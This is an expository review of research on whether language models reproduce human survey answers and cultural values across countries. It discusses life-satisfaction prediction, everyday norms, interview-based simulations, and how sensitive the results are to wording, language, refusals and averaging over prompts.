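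The results for life satisfaction were less favourable. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) asked four models to predict the life satisfaction of 64,000 people in 64 countries from their income, health, country and other details. The models included the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and smaller commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Their average errors ranged from 1.57 to 1.80 points, compared with 1.37 for an ordinary regression.

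Pataranutaporn and colleagues also compared countries after adjusting for income, health and other personal characteristics, which removes much of the composition effect. The remaining differences from the United States ranged from −2.1 to +1.0 points in the survey, but mostly stayed within half a point of zero in the models' predictions. People in Mexico, Colombia and Peru were much more satisfied than their circumstances would suggest, but the models' predictions did not show this.

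Newer models can often predict how a group's answers differ from those of its country as a whole. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 the national result for a question and asked how a group, such as an age band, had answered. For the 382 differences between a group and its country that were too large to be sampling noise, the Claude models got the direction right about 80% of the time, counting an unchanged national figure as half right. A simple statistical model based on each group's past differences reached 77%. Imam founded the company that sells a competing model tested in the same paper, so he had no commercial reason to favor Claude.

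This result is better evidence of knowledge about people than a match with national averages, because the prompt already contained the national average. But it still concerns groups. A model can correctly predict that older Poles attend church more often than younger ones without being able to predict which older Poles attend.

### Everyday norms in 90 societies

A larger model does not necessarily reproduce even the differences between countries. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, used a survey in which 25,422 people from 90 societies rated 150 scenarios, such as arguing at a party. The scenarios combine 15 kinds of behaviour with 10 situations, and the scale runs from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked four models to estimate each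 society's average rating of each scenario. They then compared the spread of these estimates across societies, measured by the standard deviation, with the spread in the survey:

| Model | Spread between societies, as a share of the survey's | Correlation across societies | Correlation across scenarios within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 | 0.83 |
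| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The two columns of correlations illustrate the same problem as Wang's pooled figure. The models were good at judging which behaviours people in a given society find more acceptable, since most societies accept singing at a party more readily than shouting at a funeral. But they were poor at judging which societies are more accepting of a given behaviour. Reporting only the correlations of about 0.85 would make the models seem to know more about cultural differences than they do.

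The models made the differences between societies too small, but within a society they spread their ratings of the 150 scenarios more widely than the respondents did, so they were not simply avoiding large numbers. The researchers tried prompts in local languages for 16 societies, which reduced this compression but did not remove it. Algeria and Saudi Arabia could be compared directly because both had used the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models reproduced the difference between them in either English or Arabic.

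The survey has weaknesses as a benchmark. About 70% of respondents were students, the samples were not nationally representative, and a typical average is based on only 54 ratings. But correcting for sampling noise raised the correlations across societies only to between 0.26 and 0.40, and telling GPT-5 to predict university students' ratings made little difference.

Accuracy depended strongly on the behaviour. For GPT-5, the average correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.07 for talking. People write much more about where public kissing causes offence than about where talking does. Wang suggests a similar explanation for the European results, in which Qwen ranked countries well on trust in institutions and badly on how safe people feel after dark. Models may reproduce what people say publicly about a country better than what its residents report about themselves.

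Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models for ratings without naming a society. For three of the four models, these default ratings were closest to the same model's ratings for the United States. But among the survey ratings from 90 societies, those of real Americans ranked only between 4th and 24th closest to the defaults, depending on the model.

### Interviews, value profiles and further training

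The best evidence that models can match individuals comes from studies that give the models much more information about each person. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. A language model then read each transcript and answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, as that person. The participants answered the same questions themselves, then answered them again two weeks later.

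The original version of the study became known for a figure of 85%. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains, this was not the share of answers that the model got right. It meant that the model was 85% as accurate as people were at repeating their own answers after two weeks. Models that knew only a person's demographic characteristics reached about 70% on this measure. Park and colleagues have since repeated the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5 and report the share of answers predicted exactly:

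| Basis of the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic characteristics | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Given only demographic characteristics, one of the strongest models of 2026 did barely better than giving everyone the same answer. Much of the problem is the limited information rather than the model, because people of the same age, sex and education disagree about many things. A smaller model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions reached 62.2% with demographic characteristics and 75.2% with interviews and survey answers.

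The interviews show that a model can represent a person, but only after that person has talked to a researcher for two hours. All the participants were American, so the study does not show whether the method works equally well in other countries.

Existing survey data can partly replace the interviews. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) used each respondent's answers to the World Values Survey questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map to write a short description of that person's values. A model then answered other questions from the survey as each of these people, and the researchers averaged the answers by country. They tested ten countries, nine of them at the edges of the map, with models that included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash.

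For most combinations of model and country, these value profiles predicted the country averages more accurately than prompts that gave the country's name or demographic characteristics. The improvement was largest for countries such as Ghana, whose averages the other prompts predicted poorly. Adding the country's name to the value profiles made only a modest difference. This is the opposite of Wang's result, in which the name accounted for nearly all of the effect, and it suggests that models can use personal details when those details concern values.

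Even so, Abels and colleagues state that their method does not imply accurate predictions for individuals. They evaluated averages and the spread of answers, and both would survive if someone shuffled the profiles within a country. The simulated answers also varied less than real ones, so the researchers adjusted the model's probability p for each answer option r:

new probability ∝ p^(1/T) × e^(β × r)

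Raising T above 1 spreads the probabilities more evenly over the options, which on its own would pull the average towards the middle of the scale. The choice of β then keeps the average where it was. T is set by comparing the model with human answers to other questions, so the more realistic spread comes from the survey data and is little evidence of what the model knew.

Another option is to train models further on survey results. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained seven open models on how people in 46 countries answered 150 World Values Survey questions, using the distribution of answers in each country. They tested the models on other countries, other questions and a separate Pew survey. For a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, the average similarity to the real distributions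 (1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence) rose from 0.61 to 0.82. On the Pew survey, it rose from 0.62 to 0.77 for one set of ten countries.

As a control, Cao and colleagues replaced the country in each test prompt with a random other one. The trained model still scored 0.79, so about four-fifths of the improvement did not depend on naming the right country. Most of what the model had learned was how people in general tend to answer these questions. It had also learned something about particular countries, which accounts for the remaining fifth, but all the models still made countries look more alike than they are. The scores were about 0.88 for new countries with familiar questions and 0.78 for new questions. With a familiar question, a model can draw on answers from other countries, much as Wang did with neighbours.

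Neither describing a person in the prompt nor training the model further seems to reproduce how opinions are related within people. According to *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), Williams and colleagues found in 2026 that neither method recovered the correlations between answers in the World Values Survey. A simulated population can therefore have the right share of people who accept divorce and the right share who trust their neighbours, but the wrong share who do both.

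### Knowledge, stereotype or memory

Suppose a model correctly predicts that few Bulgarians approve of adoption by same-sex couples. It may have learned this from the writing of many Bulgarians, from what foreigners say about Bulgaria, or from a published table of survey results. All three sources can lead to the same prediction, so a match with the country average cannot show which one the model learned from.

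The sources differ in what else they allow a model to predict. A model that had learned how different Bulgarians think should also be able to predict roughly who approves and who does not. A stereotype describes the whole country in one way, and it can be wrong even if everyone shares it. Wang cites a 2005 study of 49 cultures by Terracciano and colleagues, in which people agreed about a nation's typical character, but their descriptions did not match its members' measured personalities. A memorised table gives accurate averages only for the questions it contains.

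Wang also gave the model the wrong country's name. On normally numbered questions, the median correlation with the respondents' real countries was 0.56 with the right name, 0.40 with no name and 0.34 with a wrong one. The model's answers therefore depend on which country the prompt names, not just on whether it names one. But knowledge, stereotype and memory would all produce this result, and Wang concludes that the experiments cannot separate knowledge from stereotype.

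Exaggerated differences between groups are a better sign of stereotyping. In the European study of attitudes to AI, all four models put education groups in nearly the right order, but Grok made the gaps between them about three times their actual size. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues found that Claude made the gaps only 6% to 33% too large. By contrast, in the results from Wang and from Eriksson and colleagues, the differences between countries were too small, which does not fit simple national stereotyping. A model could still hold a stereotyped idea of a country and express it in moderate numbers.

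Memorised results are a particular concern with the World Values Survey, because its data and articles about it have been online for years. Wang's backwards rankings are some evidence against simple recall, since a model that had copied the published averages would have ranked the countries correctly whatever the numbers meant. The poor estimates of everyday norms would also be surprising if the model were recalling results. But these are only two examples, and a model may remember a famous survey and not an obscure one.

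The most direct test uses a survey conducted after the model's release. Imam had such a survey for the model the company had trained, with 2,145 group results that the underlying model could not have seen before its release. To match the real results, 4.6% of the model's predicted answers would have had to move to another option, compared with 5.1% for a prediction that every group answered like its country. The model's predictions therefore contained some information about the groups that was not copied from these results. However, 85% of the results concerned questions that had also appeared in earlier surveys. Assuming that each group's last published difference from its country had not changed gave a smaller error, 4.1%, so the model's advantage could have come from memorizing older surveys.

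## Whether wording and language move a model more than countries differ

A model can answer the same question differently when a researcher reverses the options, changes the tone of the prompt or translates it. Wang's backwards rankings are one example, and most of them came from unlabelled scales. If such changes shift a model's answers by more than the differences between country averages, the country closest to the model depends on the prompt as much as on the model.

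### Changing the format of a question

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, directly compared the effects of wording with the differences between countries. They put 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, each with four answer options, to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without changing the questions' meaning, they reversed the order of the options and varied whether the model had to reply with an option's number or its text.

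On a scale from 0 to 1, the averages of the 15 countries had a standard deviation of 0.114, or about a third of a point on a four-point question. The format changes often shifted a model's answers by more than that. If the country averages roughly follow a bell curve, a shift of one standard deviation would move a model from the middle of the 15 countries past about five of them.

The exact size of the shifts is less certain, because the formula for them is unusual:

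shift = |w₁ × average answer in format 1 − w₂ × average answer in format 2|

Here w₁ and w₂ are each format's share of all the answers. If the shares are equal, the formula gives only half the difference between the averages, so the real shifts would be twice as large as reported. If a model leaves more questions unanswered in one format than in the other, the formula can produce a shift where none exists. For example, a model that averages 0.5 in both formats but gives 60% of its valid answers in one of them would appear to shift by 0.1.

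Leaving out the neutral option can also change the result. Mazeika and colleagues used forced choices between two outcomes and reported that GPT-4o values human lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues later asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a five-point scale, and it chose the midpoint, "no preference", for every pair. When they removed that option, a ranking of countries appeared. The forced choice may reveal a slight preference that the midpoint hides, but the ranking alone doesn't show how strong that preference is.

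In a less direct test, the five models judged 600 pairs of job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist. Asking for an explanation before the rating changed the models' preference between letters with a long-term and a short-term outlook by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1. The change was only 0.015 for letters that differed in their acceptance of unequal power. The test had no human baseline, so it shows that the models' preferences are unstable but not that they vary more than countries do.

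### Inferring from some topics to others

A match on a few topics would be more informative if it predicted a match on the rest. To examine a related question, Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries by their scores on Hofstede's six dimensions, regrouped them using fewer dimensions, and measured how well the groupings agreed. They did this for the published country scores and for scores calculated from models' answers to country prompts.

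With only one or two dimensions, the groupings agreed little better than chance. Agreement rose above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical groupings, only when the researchers included most of the dimensions. Some of this rise is automatic, because five of the six dimensions usually produce much the same groups as all six.

The result was similar for real countries and for models. Even a model with perfectly stable answers could therefore match a country on individualism but not on indulgence. But the test concerns which countries resemble one another, so it is only indirect evidence about whether a model that is close to a country on some topics will also be close to it on new ones.

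The researchers also told the models to answer for each of the 15 countries. On average, the distance between the models' answers and the human answers was 6.14 times the distance between human answers from different countries. A prompt that software had optimised using real survey answers reduced this ratio to 1.94. A neighbouring country's survey results would therefore have been a better guide to a country than the model was, as Wang also found in Europe.

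Part of this gap probably comes from comparing single choices with averages. On a four-point question, a model that picks one option scores 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. If two countries average 0.48 and 0.52, they are 0.04 apart, but the nearest option is about 0.15 from either average. A real person from either country who answered the question would also be at least that far from their country's average.

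### Noise on the cultural map

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured how stable models' answers are on the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. They tested twelve models, nine of them small open ones, with 30 English prompts. The prompts combined ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "a typical person", with a neutral, friendly or combative tone. The researchers also repeated one prompt ten times to measure random variation. They then calculated a ratio for each model and question:

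noise-to-signal ratio = (standard deviation across repetitions + standard deviation across prompts) ÷ standard deviation between the models' average answers

The ratio was above 1 for 49 (42%) of the 117 model–question pairs with enough valid answers. Its denominator measures how much the twelve models differ from one another, so a ratio above 1 does not mean that noise exceeded the differences between countries. If the models nearly agreed on a question, even a little noise would push the ratio above 1, however far apart the countries were.

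A low ratio can be misleading too. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer on 25 of the 29 prompts that differed from the first one, and its answers had a standard deviation of 1.23 points on the ten-point scale. Its ratio was still only 0.57, because the models' averages had a standard deviation of 2.16 points.

To compare noise with differences between countries, a researcher would divide the noise by the standard deviation of the country averages instead. Suppose that standard deviation is 2 points for abortion. GPT-4o's answers to that question had a standard deviation of 1.03 points across repetitions and 0.98 across prompts. Adding these and dividing by 2 would give a ratio of 1.0, not the 1.38 that Nguyen and Ahmad report.

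Adding the two standard deviations also overstates the noise if its sources are independent. The combined standard deviation would then be √(1.03² + 0.98²), or 1.42 points. That is 0.71 times the assumed spread between countries and slightly less than the spread between models. Nguyen and Ahmad discuss this alternative but choose the sum as a cautious upper limit.

Nguyen and Ahmad's results on tone are easier to interpret. Changing the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units on the map, about as far apart as some countries are, but never moved Qwen2.5-3B by more than 0.11. These units may not match Tao and colleagues', because Nguyen and Ahmad built their map from country averages instead of individual answers.

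The models still leaned towards self-expression values in these tests. Ten models answered enough questions to be placed on the map, and with neutral prompts all ten were in its self-expression half, with scores from 0.88 to 6.05. On the other axis, six were on the secular-rational side and four on the traditional side. Three versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored 3.77, 3.96 and −0.60 on that axis. The evidence is therefore stronger that the models share a lean towards self-expression than that they share a position near particular countries.

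### Questions that models refuse to answer

Two of the twelve models have no position on the map because they refused some of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B gave no valid answer about homosexuality or abortion with any of the 30 prompts. AceGPT-7B, which its developers trained further on Arabic text, gave no valid answer about national pride.

Larger models showed a similar pattern in *LLMs and Cultural Values*. About 93.5% of all replies were valid, with the lowest rates on questions about national pride and abortion. Of the ten models, Qwen always gave a valid reply, while GPT-4 did so only 77% of the time. When the prompt told GPT-4 to answer as a human but named no country, 91% of its English replies were valid, compared with 36% of its Persian replies.

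Refusals can change which country comes closest, because models tend to refuse the contested questions on which countries differ most. The following invented example has three uncontroversial questions and two contested ones:

| | Distance from country A | Distance from country B |
|---|---|---|
| Each uncontroversial question | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Each contested question | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Average over all five | 1.32 | 0.58 |
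| Average if the model refuses the contested questions | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The model is closer to country B on average across all five questions, but it appears closer to country A when it refuses the two contested ones. Refusing them also makes it appear much closer to both countries than it is.

Partial refusals cause a similar problem within a single question. If a model refuses whenever it would otherwise have given a strict answer, its remaining answers will make it look too permissive. AceGPT-7B answered the abortion question for only 9 of the 30 prompts, and those answers had a standard deviation of almost 4 points. This spread contributed to the study's highest noise-to-signal ratio, 5.56.

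Filling in missing answers with a neutral one would make the model look moderate, and rewording a question to avoid refusals can raise its noise-to-signal ratio. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God", the question's median ratio was 1.45, compared with 0.95 for the survey's own wording, which asks how important God is.

The human data also have gaps on sensitive subjects. *LLMs and Cultural Values* reports that interviewers in Egypt and Iran did not ask about prostitution or casual sex, and that those in Egypt also skipped homosexuality and sex before marriage. A comparison with Egypt therefore omits several questions on which a permissive model would probably differ widely from Egyptian opinion.

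A model can also give a valid answer that isn't about human values. When asked how important leisure time is, GPT-4 sometimes chose "very important" and sometimes chose "not at all important", with the explanation that an artificial intelligence needs no leisure. Telling the model to answer as a human removes this ambiguity, but the model is then responding to that instruction as well as to the question.

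### Translating the prompt

Some researchers translate a prompt to see whether a model expresses the values of the people who speak that language. *LLMs and Cultural Values* separated the effect of language from that of naming a country. It calculated how well differences between a model's answers for 11 countries matched differences between the country averages. These are the average correlations for the ten models:

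| Prompt | World Values Survey questions | Hofstede's dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Local language, answer as a human | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Local language, answer as a person from the country | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| English, answer as a person from the country | 0.44 | 0.53 |

Changing the prompt language altered the models' answers about as much as naming a country did, but the changes it caused matched real differences between countries much less closely. English prompts that named the country worked better than local-language prompts that named it.

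Across the survey questions, the models' answers to Arabic prompts correlated at 0.26 with Egypt's averages and at 0.69 with those of both Germany and the United States. Answers to Dutch prompts correlated at 0.84 with the Netherlands' averages, but answers to English prompts reached 0.81, so most of that match did not depend on Dutch.

Translating a prompt may also change the question slightly. For example, the English version of the World Values Survey has a question about casual sex, while the official German version refers to frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships. A model's German and English answers may therefore differ because the questions differ, as human respondents' answers can.

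Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, gave GPT-4o-mini the surveys' moral questions in the languages interviewers had used in each country. Its answers varied between languages, but the variation did not match the differences between countries. They were closest to the answers of people in English-speaking and Western European countries, and the gap between Western and other countries was smaller in the model's answers than in the surveys.

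The pattern depended on the topic. GPT-4o-mini condemned tax cheating and bribery in nearly every language. On personal matters such as abortion and divorce, its answers stayed within a narrow range typical of Western countries, but on political violence they varied more between countries than people's answers do. Language therefore doesn't make all the differences between countries smaller.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, used ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, instead of survey questions. The prompts were in English or a local language, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India." Two other language models scored the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Comparing English and local-language prompts that both name the country isolates the effect of language:

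| Model | Change in score when the prompt is in the local language |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.14 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.09 (not statistically significant) |

Changing the language shifted Claude's and Gemini's advice in opposite directions, so a local language does not always bring out more collectivist advice. But the effects are small and come from ten machine-translated dilemmas. The two judging models' scores correlated at only 0.575, and the judges may score similar advice differently in Hindi and in English. Their instructions also named the user's country, so the judges' associations with that country could have influenced the scores.

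The audit's other main finding, that the models are more individualist than people in most of the ten countries, is much weaker. The audit appears to use the wrong survey questions. It takes its divorce figures from question 45, but the survey's questions about what is justifiable, including divorce, are numbered 177 to 195. Its figures also put Japan and Nigeria at exactly opposite ends of the scale. Real averages could do that only if everyone in one country gave the lowest answer and everyone in the other gave the highest, so the rescaling has probably stretched the differences between countries.

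### Why a language does not identify a country

Prompting in Arabic or Spanish doesn't pick out one national average, because people in many countries speak these languages. Suppose the average answers on divorce in three Spanish-speaking countries are 4, 5 and 7. A model that gives a single answer in Spanish must be at least 1.5 points from the first country's average or the third's. A researcher could instead compare the model with the average of all Spanish-speaking respondents, but that average depends on how many people were surveyed in each country. It is 5.3 if the three samples are equally large and 5.75 if the third is twice the size of each of the others.

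The problem also arises within countries. The latest World Values Survey in India used only Hindi, so a Hindi prompt matches the language of the interviews but not the languages of many Indians.

In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) compared Danish and Dutch, each spoken mainly in one country, with English and Portuguese, which are more widespread. They asked six models from Google and OpenAI to imagine surveying random people on a topic. Another model classified the imagined replies as for or against, and the researchers compared the share in favour with survey results.

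Five of the six models were closer to American values than to local ones when they answered in Dutch, and three were when they answered in Danish. None were when they answered in Portuguese, even though Portugal and Brazil have distinct values. If language brought out local values, the effect should have been clearest in Danish and Dutch.

The models' imagined surveys were also inconsistent. When the researchers drew repeated samples from the real survey data of a country, the results correlated at between 0.66 and 0.84. Repeated answers from the models correlated less strongly. A model's consistency predicted its match with human values better than its skill in the language did. Random error helps explain this, because it weakens correlations in a predictable way. If the survey figures contain no error, then:

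observed correlation = true correlation × √consistency

Suppose a model's underlying answers correlate at 0.8 with a country's, but its repeated answers correlate at only 0.25. The observed correlation with the country will then be 0.4, about the highest that Rystrøm and colleagues found. A low alignment score may therefore reflect unreliable answers rather than values that differ from the country's.

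### Adapting to a user, playing a person or forecasting

Prompts that name a country can set different tasks. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, gave four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey for 13 countries. Some prompts only used the local language. Others said that the user came from the country, told the model to answer as a person from there, or asked it to forecast how such a person would answer.

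For each prompt, they measured how much closer the model's answer came to the country's answer distribution than its default answer in English:

improvement = distance of the default answer − distance of the new answer

Distances run from 0 to 1, so a positive number is an improvement:

| Model | Local language only | User from the country | Play a person | Forecast a person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
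| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a forecast worked best for three of the models, but for Claude it made no difference whether the prompt asked for a forecast or a performance. Using the local language alone had almost no benefit and made Qwen's answers worse. The improvements were largest on subjects such as religion and gender roles, and small on trust in institutions and democracy.

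The prompts changed the models' answers more than they brought them closer to the country's distribution. When GPT-5.4 made forecasts, its answers moved an average of 0.261 from its English default but came only 0.073 closer to that distribution, leaving a distance of 0.270. Some of that distance is unavoidable, because a single answer cannot match the range of answers people give.

Refusals also complicate this comparison. Gemini gave usable answers to 79% of the forecasting questions and 86% of the questions that asked it to play a person. But its default answers were almost equally far from the human answers on both sets of questions, so its forecasts probably weren't better because the questions were easier.

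These differences make it hard to compare studies that use different framings. Tao and colleagues told models to play an average person from a country, while Durmus and colleagues asked how someone from a country would answer. A model could score higher in one study than in the other even if its knowledge and values were the same in both.

### How much averaging over prompts can recover

Researchers could respond to this evidence by averaging a model's answers over many prompts instead of relying on one. Differences caused by wording could then largely cancel out, as individual differences do in a survey average. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers on homosexuality had a standard deviation of 1.23 points across 30 prompts. If those prompts were a random sample of possible wordings, their average would have a standard error of 1.23 ÷ √30, or 0.22 points. A researcher could then distinguish between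 countries a full point apart, but not a tenth of a point apart.

Prompts are not a random sample, however. All 30 were in English, used the same answer scales and described a human respondent, so averaging over them cannot remove an effect they share. Nguyen and Ahmad also found that, on average, both the friendly and the combative tone pushed models towards self-expression and secular-rational values. The overall average therefore depends on how many prompts of each tone the researcher includes, much as a country's average depends on how many graduates it has.

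Adding more wordings in the same few formats soon stops helping. Suppose a researcher tests the same number of wordings in each of several formats, such as different tones or option orders:

variance of the average = (variance between formats ÷ number of formats) + (variance between wordings ÷ total number of prompts)

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.4 points between formats and 1 point between wordings in the same format. Three formats with ten wordings each give a standard error of 0.29 points. With a thousand wordings in each format, the standard error would still be 0.23 points, so the researcher would have to test more formats to reduce it much further.

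There is fairly good evidence that a broad lean survives such changes. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place leaned towards self-expression values, and Durmus and colleagues' main conclusions held when they shuffled the answer options. Khan and colleagues do not reject cultural comparisons altogether, but recommend that researchers commit to their methods in advance and look for prompts that would overturn their results.

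Exact positions are much less secure. Nguyen and Ahmad reused Tao and colleagues' ten neutral descriptions and placed GPT-4o about 0.45 units from the reference position they took from that study. Their different way of building the map may account for some of this gap, but the gap is far larger than the 0.01 difference between GPT-4o's distances to Finland and Andorra in Tao and colleagues' study. A researcher could report how often each country comes closest instead of naming a single closest country. If Finland is closest for 12 of 30 prompts, Andorra for 10 and Sweden for 8, the model's default answers are close to all three and do not single out Finland.
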